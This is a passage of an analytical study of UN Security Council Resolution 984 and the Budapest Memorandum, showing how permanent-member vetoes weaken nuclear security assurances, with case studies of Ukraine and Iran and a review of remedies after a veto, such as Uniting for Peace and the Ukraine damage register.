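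Members have seldom observed the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. Two permanent members, France and the United Kingdom, abstained in 1946 on a complaint by Syria and Lebanon, but refused to concede that a dispute existed. The United Kingdom abstained again in 1947, on the Corfu Channel and on Egypt. India and Pakistan, which had no veto to give up, complied most consistently, abstaining on every relevant resolution on their own dispute while they held elected seats in the early 1950s. Argentina was the last member to abstain under the rule, in June 1960, and no member has formally raised the matter since April 2000. When Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft on Ukraine in 2014, the Council did not discuss whether it should have abstained.

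Even if strictly enforced, the duty to abstain would leave a gap because it applies only to parties to a dispute. Council members have argued over whether it should also cover a state that gives one side substantial diplomatic, political and military support, but have not established that it does. A permanent member protecting an attacker could therefore veto an investigation without breaking the rule as members have applied it.

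The Council can act under Chapter VII without investigating first. It can determine under Article 39 that aggression has occurred, then call for provisional measures such as a ceasefire (Article 40), impose sanctions (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42). Any permanent member can veto each of these decisions, and a Council member may vote on them even if it is the attacker.

| Step | Charter article | Votes needed | Can a permanent member veto it? | Must an attacker on the Council abstain? |
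|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter reporting the attack | 35 | None | No | No vote takes place |
| Placing the attack on the agenda | 27 | Nine | No | No |
| Debate, with the victim present | 32 | None, or nine if a member objects | No | No |
| Investigation | 34 | Nine | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| Recommended terms of settlement | 36 and 37 | Nine | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| Finding of aggression | 39 | Nine | Yes | No |
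| Sanctions | 41 | Nine | Yes | No |
| Force | 42 | Nine | Yes | No |

A permanent member may be able to stop the help without casting its veto. The United Nations study mentions that the Council did not vote on some early membership applications when members could foresee a veto. Sponsors of a draft resolution on a nuclear attack might likewise weaken it in advance to keep one government from objecting.

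### What a veto leaves standing in Resolution 984

Several parts of Resolution 984 do not need a Council decision: reporting the attack (paragraph 3), answering the victim's request for practical aid (the first half of paragraph 5), immediate assistance from states the resolution does not name (paragraph 7) and self-defence (paragraph 9). The right of self-defence lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. If a veto prevents those measures, the right remains and willing states may still defend the victim.

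Paragraphs 4 and 6, on investigation, restoring peace and compensation, depend on the Council, as does the second half of paragraph 5, on further measures the Council might consider. A permanent member can therefore block any of these measures.

The parts of Resolution 984 that a veto cannot block do not oblige any state to help the victim. The five permanent members promise to raise the case in the Council and seek action, without guaranteeing that the Council will act.

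Resolution 984 is therefore a Council-dependent assurance, meaning a positive assurance whose promised help requires a Security Council decision. An assurance of this kind fails when three conditions hold together:

1. A likely attacker, or a state that protects it, is among the guarantors.
2. The promised help needs that guarantor's consent.
3. No duty to help survives if the Council fails to decide.

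Changing any one of these conditions would remove this weakness. If no guarantor wanted to protect the attacker, nobody would use the veto. If the Council could act by majority, the other members could outvote a hostile guarantor. If each guarantor had promised to help whatever the Council did, a veto would stop the resolution, but the remaining four would still owe the victim their help.

The states that might attack with nuclear weapons are, to an unusual degree, the same states that promise help against such an attack. The overlap was smaller in 1968, when the People's Republic of China had no vote on the Council and the Council could in principle have acted against it. The People's Republic took over China's seat in 1971 and gained its veto. By 1995, all five powers making the promise could also block the help.

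### An illustration with assumed probabilities

A simple calculation shows how much the overlap could matter. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker is a permanent member or has the protection of one, and assume that this member always vetoes help. Let *r* be the chance that the Council acts when nobody has that reason to veto. Help then arrives through the Council only if the attacker is unprotected, which has probability 1 − *q*, and the Council acts, which has probability *r*:

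chance of help = (1 − *q*) × *r*

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five permanent members and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. If each is equally likely to be the attacker, the chance *q* that a veto blocks help is at least 5/9, because five of the nine have a veto. The chance of help therefore cannot exceed 4/9, or about 44 per cent, even if the Council acts in every other case. If it acts in three-quarters of those cases, the chance falls to one in three. If permanent members also protect two of the other four states, *q* rises to 7/9 and the maximum chance of help falls to 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

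These figures are not forecasts, because nuclear-armed states are not equally likely to attack. The risk depends on the victim's location, its quarrels with other governments and whether it has a nuclear-armed ally. If a state's only nuclear-armed enemy is a permanent member, *q* is 1 and no help will come through the Council. *q* may be close to zero for a state that fears only a nuclear-armed country with no permanent member to protect it, and the promise then depends mainly on the Council's willingness to act. There is also no useful record for estimating the odds, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

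The average also misrepresents the odds an attacker would consider. A victim might not know in advance who will attack it, but the attacker knows whether it has a veto. A permanent member planning an attack can treat the chance of Council action against it as zero, however likely action is against other attackers, so the threat would not deter it.

### What the critics said in 1995

Before the UN Security Council voted on Resolution 984, several delegates objected that a permanent member could veto the promised help. Indonesia's Wisnumurti, speaking for the non-aligned parties to the NPT, asked how a "veto-bound Council" could stop a nuclear-weapon state that was itself the aggressor. Nigeria's Gambari complained that the draft did not prescribe what the Council should do if the aggressor was a permanent member. He looked forward to guarantees that would not be "vulnerable to the use of the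 veto".

Ukraine's Zlenko and Egypt's Elaraby disagreed about whom the promise was meant to deter. Zlenko reasoned that because only five states were officially recognized as nuclear powers, the assurances must ultimately be directed at those five, to deter each other. He suggested adding a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and a "renunciation of the unanimity principle" when the Council dealt with the use or threat of nuclear weapons.

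Elaraby thought the draft was meant for attacks by states other than the five permanent members. The five had promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states, so he took the expected attacker to be a state outside the NPT or a party that had secretly broken it. He asked why, in that case, the text was "vetoable". If the five never expected to be accused, they would lose little by giving up the veto in these cases. Keeping it suggested that they wanted to protect themselves or their friends, or at least to avoid setting a precedent.

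The five permanent members could have promised not to vote against assistance to a victim of a nuclear attack. A resolution cannot amend the Charter, but governments can promise how they will use their votes, and this promise would have left Article 27 unchanged. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989 and have urged the other permanent members to use theirs less, according to *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, a guide by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Voluntary restraint is therefore possible, and governments later tried to extend it.

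Algeria's Lamamra wanted to place the resolution firmly under Chapter VII and have the Council respond with "automatic and unconditional action". Chapter VII alone would not have removed the veto problem, because a permanent member accused of an attack has no duty to abstain from votes under that chapter. Automatic action might have, because the Council would have taken the decisive vote in April 1995, when all five permanent members were willing to support the principle, instead of after an attack, when one of them might be accused of it.

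None of the five sponsors mentioned the veto in their speeches that day. France's Mérimée came closest when he pledged that his country would bring cases to the Council, a step no permanent member can veto.

### Is the promise meant for other attackers?

Elaraby meant his account of the draft as a criticism, but it also provides the draft's best defence. On this account, the five powers' promises of non-use address nuclear attack by the five, and the positive assurance addresses attack by any other state. The expected attacker therefore could not veto the help, because it would not be a permanent member. Martínez Blanco of Honduras saw some value in this, and thought the package could help dispel the fears that certain states' "ambiguous and undeclared nuclear policies" had created among their neighbours.

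Other speakers thought that the five powers' agreement would discourage an attack. Hungary's Molnár said that their "unity of intent" added a powerful deterrent to nuclear aggression or blackmail. Romania's Gorita, whose country had lost one nuclear protector without gaining another, said that the resolution and the declarations together carried "significant political weight". On this view, a government that had sponsored Resolution 984 would be embarrassed to veto help for a victim, and an attacker outside the five could not count on a friend among them to cast that veto.

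The defence is reasonable if the attacker is an isolated state outside the five permanent members. All five would have an interest in punishing that state, if only to discourage others from acquiring nuclear weapons, and none would have an obvious reason to object.

The positive assurance is weak against the permanent members themselves. A state would need help against one of them only if that member broke its promise not to use nuclear weapons, and the member could then veto the help. Fear of embarrassment would do very little to prevent the veto, since a government prepared to use a nuclear weapon has already accepted much greater political damage than a veto would cause. Four of the five non-use pledges also contain exceptions, so the attacker might deny having broken its promise and then vote on whether its own act was aggression.

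Botswana's Legwaila raised another case that the defence does not cover. He said that non-nuclear-weapon states should also ask for protection in a war between nuclear-weapon states, because the fallout would reach them too. If the war were between permanent members, either could block a Council response. States harmed only by fallout might not qualify for the assurance anyway, because it covers victims of aggression with nuclear weapons and does not specify whether that includes them.

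Each of the four nuclear-armed states outside the five permanent members has at least one possible defender with a veto. By August 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had cast ninety-five vetoes, often to protect Israel. Russia, counting the Soviet years, had blocked 162 resolutions, and it had joined China in more than three-quarters of China's vetoes. China and Russia have voted against even discussing North Korea, which suggests that it has some protection too. Pakistan has close ties to China, and India has long-standing ties to Russia.

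These relationships do not show what a protector would do after a nuclear attack. Most past vetoes concerned much less serious matters, and China and Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006. A protector that had not known about an attack beforehand might be as alarmed as anyone else, and in that case the political damage Gorita had in mind could make a real difference to its vote.

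A permanent member protecting the attacker could also block only some of the help. It could vote for medical relief and an appeal for calm while threatening to veto sanctions, a finding of aggression or the use of force. The victim would then receive aid for its wounded but no protection against a second strike. This would probably be easier to defend in public than refusing all help.

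## What happened when attacked states turned to the Council?

Russia has vetoed three Security Council drafts about its seizure of Ukrainian territory, although in 1994 it had promised to seek the Council's help for Ukraine in a nuclear emergency. Iran got no help from the Council either when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. None of the attackers used nuclear weapons, so the event Resolution 984 was written for has never occurred. But Ukraine and Iran both took their complaints to a Council on which an accused state had a veto.

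### What three nuclear powers promised Ukraine

Ukraine inherited part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It agreed to remove the weapons and join the NPT, and in Budapest on 5 December 1994 it signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994) with Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In paragraph 4, the three nuclear powers repeated an existing promise to "seek immediate United Nations Security Council action to provide assistance to Ukraine" if it suffered an act of aggression or faced "a threat of aggression in which nuclear weapons are used".

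Four months after the Budapest Memorandum, in paragraph 3 of Resolution 984, the Council recognised that all five permanent members would seek Council help on the same terms for every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. Both texts use the verb "seek", so the promise has the same limits in each. Russia, the neighbour Ukraine most feared, was one of the three guarantors in Budapest and could veto the help it had promised to seek.

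According to Euromaidan Press (2014), Ukraine had asked for guarantees that amounted to an alliance, but none of the three would give them, and it received the assurances other NPT members already had. Ukraine's delegate, Zlenko, was still hopeful in April 1995. He told the UN Security Council that the memorandum could form the basis of a universal, legally binding document, though some of its provisions reflected Ukraine's unique situation.

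Paragraph 6 of the memorandum is broader than paragraph 4 but offers less. All four signatories agreed to consult if a situation "raises a question concerning these commitments", which include respecting Ukraine's borders, not using or threatening force against it and not coercing it economically. Paragraph 6 therefore applies to a conventional invasion, even without a nuclear threat. But it does not mention the Security Council or any kind of assistance, and a signatory accused of breaking its commitments can stay away from the meeting.

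Governments have also disagreed about whether the memorandum is legally binding. Czolij, in *The Budapest Memorandum reality check*, wrote that Washington and London considered their commitment limited, largely because the English text refers to "assurances". The equally valid Ukrainian text refers to "guarantees". Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, after losing Crimea, but registration does not settle whether it is binding. The memorandum has a better claim to be binding than the five declarations of 1995 because the governments negotiated and signed a common text.

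### Three vetoes

Russian forces took control of Crimea in late February and early March 2014. On 5 March the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris for consultations under the memorandum. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who had cast his country's vote for Resolution 984 in 1995, was in Paris but did not attend.

Ten days later the Council voted on an American draft that urged states not to recognise the next day's referendum in Crimea. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Text Urging Member States Not to Recognize* (2014) records thirteen votes in favour, one against (Russia) and one abstention (China). The American, Chilean and Lithuanian delegates cited the Budapest Memorandum's promises about borders and force, not its paragraph 4. Russia's Vitaly Churkin answered that the people of Crimea had a right to self-determination.

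The draft was mild and neither imposed sanctions nor authorised force. Luxembourg's delegate, Sylvie Lucas, described it as implementing Chapter VI of the Charter, under which a party to a dispute is supposed to abstain, but Russia still voted.

Ukraine kept trying to use the consultation clause. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference on 19 February 2022 that Ukraine had asked for consultations three times since 2014 without success and would now ask again. His foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, made the request on 21 February. He addressed it to the members of the Security Council (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine seeks urgent UN Security Council meeting over Russia threat*, 2022), although paragraph 6 commits only the four signatories to consult.

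The Council met that evening at Ukraine's request. Ukraine had invoked Articles 34 and 35 of the Charter, so the meeting did not depend on the memorandum. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), the request came after President Vladimir Putin recognised two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine as independent. Russia, which held the Council's monthly presidency, first proposed a private meeting but agreed to an open one when France, the United States and others asked. Several members accused Russia of violating Ukraine's sovereignty but did not indicate what the Council would do next.

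Russia launched its full-scale invasion three days later. On 25 February the Council voted on a draft from Albania and the United States that would have required Russia to stop using force and withdraw completely. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia vetoed it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*. Britain's representative, Barbara Woodward, rejected Russia's claim that it was defending itself.

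Norway's delegate, Mona Juul, said that Russia, as a party, should have abstained. The sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII before the vote in the hope of wider support, which strengthened her argument because the duty to abstain does not cover enforcement under that chapter. But an order to stop fighting and withdraw looks more like enforcement than a proposal for peaceful settlement, so Russia had a plausible reply, though it did not need one because the Council counted its vote. Ukraine's delegate, Sergiy Kyslytsya, also objected to Russia chairing a meeting on a matter that directly concerned it.

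The third veto came on 30 September 2022, the day Putin proclaimed the annexation of four Ukrainian regions. The draft resolution would have declared the preceding referendums invalid and again told Russia to withdraw. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Condemning Moscow's Referenda* records ten votes in favour and Russia's against, with Brazil, China, Gabon and India abstaining. Ten was only one more than the draft would have needed without a veto. Russia's delegate, Vassily Nebenzia, asked, "Do you seriously expect Russia to consider and support such a draft?" He said the Council had never adopted a resolution directly condemning one of its own members.

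Ukraine still received help despite the vetoes. Two days after the February veto, the Council used a procedural vote to send the matter to the General Assembly. At that meeting, the United States announced $350 million in aid, including military assistance, and Norway announced $226 million in humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Calls Emergency Special Session of General Assembly on Ukraine Crisis* (2022). Neither Resolution 984 nor the memorandum obliged them to send this aid, so they could reduce or stop it.

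By 2025 the guarantors that had not attacked Ukraine no longer agreed with each other. In February that year the Council adopted Resolution 2774, which called for a lasting peace without naming an aggressor or mentioning Ukraine's sovereignty. razomua.media's *Ukraine demands Security Council resolution* gives the vote as ten in favour and five abstentions. The United States and Russia voted in favour, while the United Kingdom and France abstained. Because Russia held a veto, the Council could agree on the war only in terms that Russia would accept.

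The Council was still hearing complaints about the war in 2026. At an emergency meeting on 19 May, Ukraine's delegate, Andrii Melnyk, accused Russia of "nuclear blackmail". He urged the other four permanent members not to ignore Russia's nuclear drills with Belarus (Ukrinform, *Ukraine at UN Security Council urges nuclear powers not to ignore Russia-Belarus*). He also asked for new sanctions targeting Russia's nuclear arsenal, but Russia could veto them if they were proposed in the Council. In August, Denmark's foreign minister read out a statement by fifty states demanding an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. The United States did not join it, according to a report for the Russian state broadcaster (Popov, 2026, *США в ООН не присоединились к антироссийскому заявлению по конфликту на Украине*).

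### Did Resolution 984 ever apply to Ukraine?

The vetoes on Ukraine mostly don't test Resolution 984, because it concerns nuclear aggression and Russia fought with conventional weapons. None of the three vetoed drafts was an attempt to get the help that the five permanent members had promised in 1995 to seek.

Paragraph 4 of the memorandum probably required Russia, Britain and the United States to seek Council action only in cases of nuclear aggression against Ukraine. It refers to Ukraine as a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, and the three governments were reaffirming an existing commitment, which had always concerned nuclear aggression. But the words "in which nuclear weapons are used" come after both "an act of aggression" and "a threat of aggression", and a lawyer could argue that they qualify only the threat. The three governments would then have had to seek Council action after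 any act of aggression against Ukraine. Resolution 984 has tighter wording that rules out this broader reading.

In January 2016 Lavrov made a much narrower claim about the memorandum. He said that it contained "only one obligation", not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and that nobody had threatened to do so. Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* called this "patently and absurdly false". In the memorandum, Russia also reaffirmed its commitment to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force. *Russian foreign minister cynically claims Russia is not violating Budapest Memorandum* (Tyshchenko, 2025) reports that Lavrov was still giving a similar account in October 2025.

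His other point, that there was no nuclear threat, became harder to defend after 2022. Both Resolution 984 and the memorandum cover threats as well as attacks. The phrase "threat of aggression in which nuclear weapons are used" most naturally means a threat to carry out a nuclear attack, so it can apply before any weapon is used. Several Russian statements and actions might qualify.

| Date | What Russia said or did | Whom it seemed to be warning | Does it fit the trigger? |
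|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Putin warned of unprecedented consequences for anyone who interfered | Mainly NATO members | Weakly, since the warning was for states that might help Ukraine |
| 27 February 2022 | Putin put nuclear forces on alert | NATO governments, whose statements and sanctions he cited | Arguably, since Russia was invading Ukraine at the time |
| 21 September 2022 | Putin said he would defend Russian territory by all available means and was not bluffing | Ukraine and its supporters | Probably, since Russia was about to claim four Ukrainian regions |
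| May 2026 | Russia held nuclear drills with Belarus | No named state | Weakly, unless a demand on Ukraine came with them |

The September 2022 statement is the strongest candidate for meeting the condition in both texts, because it arguably threatened nuclear aggression. The territory Russia was about to claim belonged to Ukraine, so a nuclear strike on Ukrainian troops for retaking it would have been aggression, even though Russia could call it self-defence. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that declaring a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the force itself would be unlawful.

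A month later Ukraine did rely on paragraph 4. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had told foreign counterparts that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Ukrainian officials suspected that Russia was accusing them of something it planned to do itself. Ukrainian News' *Ukraine demands immediate action by UN Security Council* reported that Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, wrote that the world had to respond to Russia's nuclear blackmail and demanded compliance with paragraph 4. He also invited the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civil nuclear programmes, to send missions.

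Ukraine's demand had a weaker legal basis than one citing Putin's September speech would have had. A dirty bomb causes no nuclear explosion and is not normally considered a nuclear weapon. Ukraine therefore had to argue that Russia's accusation was part of a Russian nuclear threat, which other governments could suspect but not easily prove. The Council discussed the accusation behind closed doors, at Russia's request, and took no decision. The IAEA was more useful. Its inspectors visited three Ukrainian sites and reported in early November that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

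Neither Resolution 984 nor the memorandum specifies who decides whether a threat has occurred, so each guarantor can decide for itself whether to go to the Council. Russia could not have stopped Britain or the United States from doing so. American delegates criticised Russia's nuclear statements in Council meetings, but no permanent member proposed a resolution to help Ukraine against a nuclear threat. They may have seen no point in proposing one that Russia was certain to veto, or may have trusted more in their own warnings. In September 2022, for example, the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Russia would face catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons.

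If someone had proposed such a resolution, the Council would have had to decide whether there was a threat, and Russia would have had a veto. Russia vetoed a mild draft resolution on the Crimean referendum, so it would hardly have allowed the Council to find that it was threatening nuclear aggression. The objection is correct about the scope of Resolution 984, but it does not make the promise reliable. The Ukrainian case suggests that Russia would have vetoed the help even if everyone had agreed that Resolution 984 applied.

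### Iran and the limits of the promise

Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the two countries that bombed it in June 2025 both have nuclear weapons. One of them, the United States, is also a permanent member of the Security Council and a sponsor of Resolution 984. Flatoff and Kimball reported that Iran's delegates and others stressed the attackers' nuclear status at the 2026 NPT review conference and said that the attacks on Iran's safeguarded nuclear facilities had broken international law.

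Resolution 984 did not apply to the Israeli and United States strikes on Iran because they used conventional weapons. The resolution covers only attacks with nuclear weapons, whatever else the attacker owns, so it does not cover a conventional strike on a nuclear facility, even one that releases radiation. Iran could still complain to the Council under the Charter, as any state can. The Council held emergency meetings that June, and China, Pakistan and Russia circulated a draft resolution calling for an immediate ceasefire. They did not put it to a vote before the fighting stopped, and the United States could have vetoed it.

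In 1995 even the strongest critics of Resolution 984 accepted that its assurances covered only nuclear attacks. Egypt's Elaraby told the UN Security Council that for a conventional attack "one can swallow" a response limited to raising the matter and seeking assistance. Iran's delegate, Kharrazi, did not ask for the promise to cover conventional attacks either. Limiting it to nuclear attacks was reasonable, but this left out the attacks that non-nuclear-weapon states were more likely to suffer.

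Iran might not have been entitled to help even if it had been attacked with nuclear weapons. The American declaration of 1995 applies only to states that comply with the NPT, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement the day before the first Israeli strikes. The United States, which itself attacked Iran, could have cited that finding as a reason not to seek help for the country.

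Iran did have friends with vetoes. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran, although eleven members supported it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). A friendly permanent member can stop the Council from acting against a state, but it cannot make the Council defend that state if another permanent member objects.

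### Russia as a guarantor of Ukraine

The same problem returned in late March 2022, when Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Istanbul to negotiate an end to the war. They outlined a treaty under which Ukraine would stay neutral and without nuclear weapons. In return, a group of guarantors including all five permanent members would protect it. If anyone attacked Ukraine, the guarantors would hold urgent consultations and then help it, possibly by closing its airspace, supplying weapons or using armed force.

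Ukraine and Russia disagreed about what the guarantors would do after the consultations. Ukraine wanted each guarantor to have its own duty to help. In a draft dated 15 April 2022, which The New York Times published two years later, Russia proposed that the guarantors act only if they all agreed. Ukraine rejected this because, if Russia attacked again, the other guarantors would have needed Russia's permission to respond.

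Under Russia's version, the guarantors' help would have needed the consent of Russia, itself a guarantor and the likely attacker. If Russia refused, the others would have had no duty to act, so the assurance would have had the same weakness as one that depends on the Council. Ukraine's version kept Russia as a guarantor but would have removed its power to block the others. It was also much more demanding, because the United States and other guarantors, which had not taken part in drafting the text, might have had to fight Russia. The negotiations broke down that spring with this and other questions unresolved.

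Russia still favored the Istanbul approach in August 2025, when European governments were discussing how to protect Ukraine after a ceasefire. Lavrov recommended that Russia and the other permanent members be among the guarantors, and said that talking about guarantees without Russia was a road to nowhere.

In November 2026 the two sides' public accounts of the talks still differed. Jared Kushner, an envoy of President Donald Trump, said on 19 November that Russia was comfortable with guarantees based on Article 5 of the NATO treaty. That article requires each ally to assist a member that is attacked, though the ally chooses how, and no Security Council vote is needed. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said his government could discuss guarantees only once Ukraine accepted that it would never join NATO. He also ruled out any form of "quasi-membership", according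 to Xinhua's *Ukraine must rule out NATO membership before discussing security guarantees, Russia says* (2026).

Kushner's and Ryabkov's statements are compatible if Russia would accept a promise modelled on Article 5 from states acting outside NATO. But neither man said whether Russia still wanted to be a guarantor, or whether the other guarantors could help Ukraine without Russia's agreement.

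## What can the United Nations do for a victim after a veto?

After a veto, other governments can still arm the victim, send it doctors and money, and condemn the attacker in the General Assembly. Ukraine received all of this support after Russia's veto of 25 February 2022, some of it within days. But Russia has not withdrawn or paid compensation, and only compulsion could have made it do either.

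### Self-defence, with or without allies

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence when an armed attack occurs against a UN member. Collective self-defence means that other states may fight on the victim's side without a Council vote. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the victim must first declare itself under attack and ask for help. The force must also be necessary and proportionate, and the states using it must report to the Council immediately.

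The veto can even protect this right, because a permanent member helping the victim can block Council measures that would end it.

Article 51 refers to an armed attack, not to a threat. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but few nuclear threats are specific enough to meet that test. A threatened state can still ask friendly states for weapons or invite their troops onto its territory, although those states would have no clear right to attack the government making the threat.

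The larger weakness is that Article 51 obliges nobody to help. American military aid was on its way to Ukraine within three days of the invasion, and many countries later sent much more. Yet no NATO government sent troops to fight Russia in 2022, although Article 51 would have allowed it. President Putin had aimed his nuclear warnings largely at those governments, and governments willing to fight would probably be even harder to find after a nuclear strike.

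### Doctors, food and money

Paragraph 5 of Resolution 984 invites states to aid the victim, and this aid requires only a request from the victim and a willing donor. UN agencies can also respond under their own mandates.

UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, has published a timeline of the UN's early response to the invasion of Ukraine. The Secretary-General appointed a crisis coordinator, Amin Awad, on the day of the veto. The UN appealed for $1.7 billion on 1 March, and its first aid convoy for the war zone in eastern Ukraine arrived on 18 March, three weeks after the veto. The UN and its partners helped 11 million people in the country in 2023.

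An attacker that controls the territory can obstruct aid without a veto. Russian forces had surrounded Mariupol by early March 2022, but Russia agreed "in principle" only in late April to let the UN and the Red Cross help evacuate people.

Three weeks would also be far too slow for people with severe burns or radiation sickness. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned for years that no government or agency could deal adequately with the casualties of a nuclear explosion in a populated area. A veto cannot stop this kind of help, but much of it might arrive too late.

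### How Uniting for Peace works

The General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in November 1950, after Soviet vetoes had stopped the Council from acting further on the Korean War. It lets the Assembly take up a crisis when the Council is deadlocked:

1. A permanent member's veto prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression.
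2. If the Assembly is not in session, any nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency special session. The Council's vote on this is procedural, so no member can veto it.
3. The Assembly can meet within 24 hours of the request.
4. It debates the crisis and may recommend collective measures. For a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, these can include armed force, but for a threat alone they cannot.
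5. A recommendation passes if two-thirds of the members voting for or against support it. Abstentions do not count.
6. The Assembly can adjourn the session without closing it and resume when members ask, with no need to go back to the Council.

The Council used the procedure for Ukraine on 27 February 2022, two days after the veto, by eleven votes to one with three abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Council had last called such a session in 1982. Russia's delegate, Vassily Nebenzia, objected that attempts to get around his country's veto undermined the Charter. The session opened the next day, and on 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw.

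Reopening it has been easy. The United Nations' *Eleventh Emergency Special Session*, a record of the meetings and of who requested them, lists only two governments, Albania and Ukraine, behind the request for October 2022. The Assembly rejected Russia's annexations that month, twelve days after Russia had vetoed a Council draft on the referendums. Apart from a resolution on reparations, the main votes on the war have been these:

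| Date | What the Assembly did | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Demanded that Russia withdraw | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 24 March 2022 | Demanded protection for civilians and aid workers | 140 | 5 | 38 |
| 7 April 2022 | Suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| 12 October 2022 | Declared the annexations invalid | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| 23 February 2023 | Demanded withdrawal again | 141 | 7 | 32 |
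| 24 February 2025 | Adopted a text backed by Ukraine and European states on a just and lasting peace | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| 24 February 2025 | Adopted an American text after amending it | 93 | 8 | 73 |
| December 2025 | Demanded the return of Ukrainian children | 91 | 12 | 57 |
| 24 February 2026 | Called for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire | 107 | 12 | 51 |

Support in the General Assembly has fallen since 2023. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for the resolution demanding the return of Ukrainian children, but it passed because abstentions do not count towards the required two-thirds majority, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Demands Immediate Return of Ukrainian Children* confirms. The United States, which had helped to call the session in 2022, voted against the Ukrainian and European text in February 2025. It abstained a year later, and its delegate said that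 some of the wording would probably distract from peace negotiations, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Marks 'Grim' Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026).

### Why the Assembly cannot compel

UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, but this duty does not extend to decisions of the General Assembly, which may discuss and recommend under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter. In a 1962 advisory opinion on peacekeeping costs, the International Court of Justice held that only the Council can order coercive action, but that the Assembly may recommend a peacekeeping force if the states concerned agree to it.

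The Assembly can take binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, including its budget and the membership of its bodies. Russia's suspension from the Human Rights Council therefore took effect without Russia's consent, though it was a small penalty for a government at war.

RTHK's *UN passes motion calling for Ukraine truce* (2026) described the latest resolution as not legally binding but carrying political weight. That weight depends on which governments back the resolution. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council action after Israel had invaded Egypt in coordination with them. The General Assembly met in emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. The first peacekeepers reached Egypt in mid-November, about two weeks after the vetoes. British and French forces had left by Christmas, mainly because the United States had put heavy financial pressure on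 Britain.

No government has had comparable leverage over Russia. The General Assembly also hasn't used all its power. During the Korean War it recommended an arms embargo on China, but in its session on Ukraine it has not recommended sanctions or armed force. Governments that have punished Russia did so under their own laws, and other countries remained free to trade with it.

The Assembly can use the procedure just as quickly against another permanent member, but it has just as little power to compel compliance. In June 2025, a week after the United States vetoed a similar draft in the Council, the Assembly demanded a ceasefire in Gaza by 149 votes to 12, with 19 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025), but the fighting continued for months.

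### Compensation without a payer

The Council can require an aggressor to compensate victims when no permanent member objects. In 1991, four years before it raised compensation in Resolution 984, it set up a compensation commission after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and required Iraq to pay into the commission's fund from oil revenue. The commission paid claimants $52.4 billion and finished its work in 2022.

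Russia can veto such a scheme in the Security Council, so Ukraine's supporters went to the General Assembly. On 14 November 2022 the Assembly recognised that Russia must make reparation and recommended that states create a register of damage. The resolution received 94 votes in favour, and more than seventy members abstained. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that had expelled Russia in March 2022, set up the register in The Hague in May 2023 and opened it to claims in April 2024.

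The register now accepts all 43 planned categories of claim, from the death of a relative to environmental damage. It had received 195,000 claims and recorded about 65,000 of them by the end of September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026). *In the digital realm of the "RD4U"* (Anderson, 2026) puts the number received at about 200,000 by mid-November. Staff check whether each claim meets the criteria but do not decide what anyone should receive.

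A separate commission is supposed to make those decisions. The Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025) opened for signature on 16 December 2025. It can come into force no sooner than three months after 25 signatories have ratified it, and the contributions of those that ratify must make up at least half of the register's 2025 budget. By 1 October 2026, forty countries and the European Union had signed, but only nine countries and the EU had ratified, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10 of required* (2026). About ten more governments had told Ukraine they would ratify soon.

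The commission will cover only damage since 24 February 2022, so losses in Crimea from 2014 are outside its mandate unless every member ratifies an amendment. Its members will pay its running costs until Russia joins. Two provisions in the text require Russia to bear those costs, an overlap that Magliveras (2025), a professor of international law, found problematic. Neither will raise any money while Russia stays out, and Russia can join only if it accepts responsibility and agrees to pay.

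The awards have no funding. Under Article 21 of the convention, the members expect Russia to pay and do not have to pay in its place. Claimants cannot enforce an award in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly permits it. The convention mentions a possible compensation fund, but nobody has created one, and the members have put off deciding how to pay awards until money becomes available.

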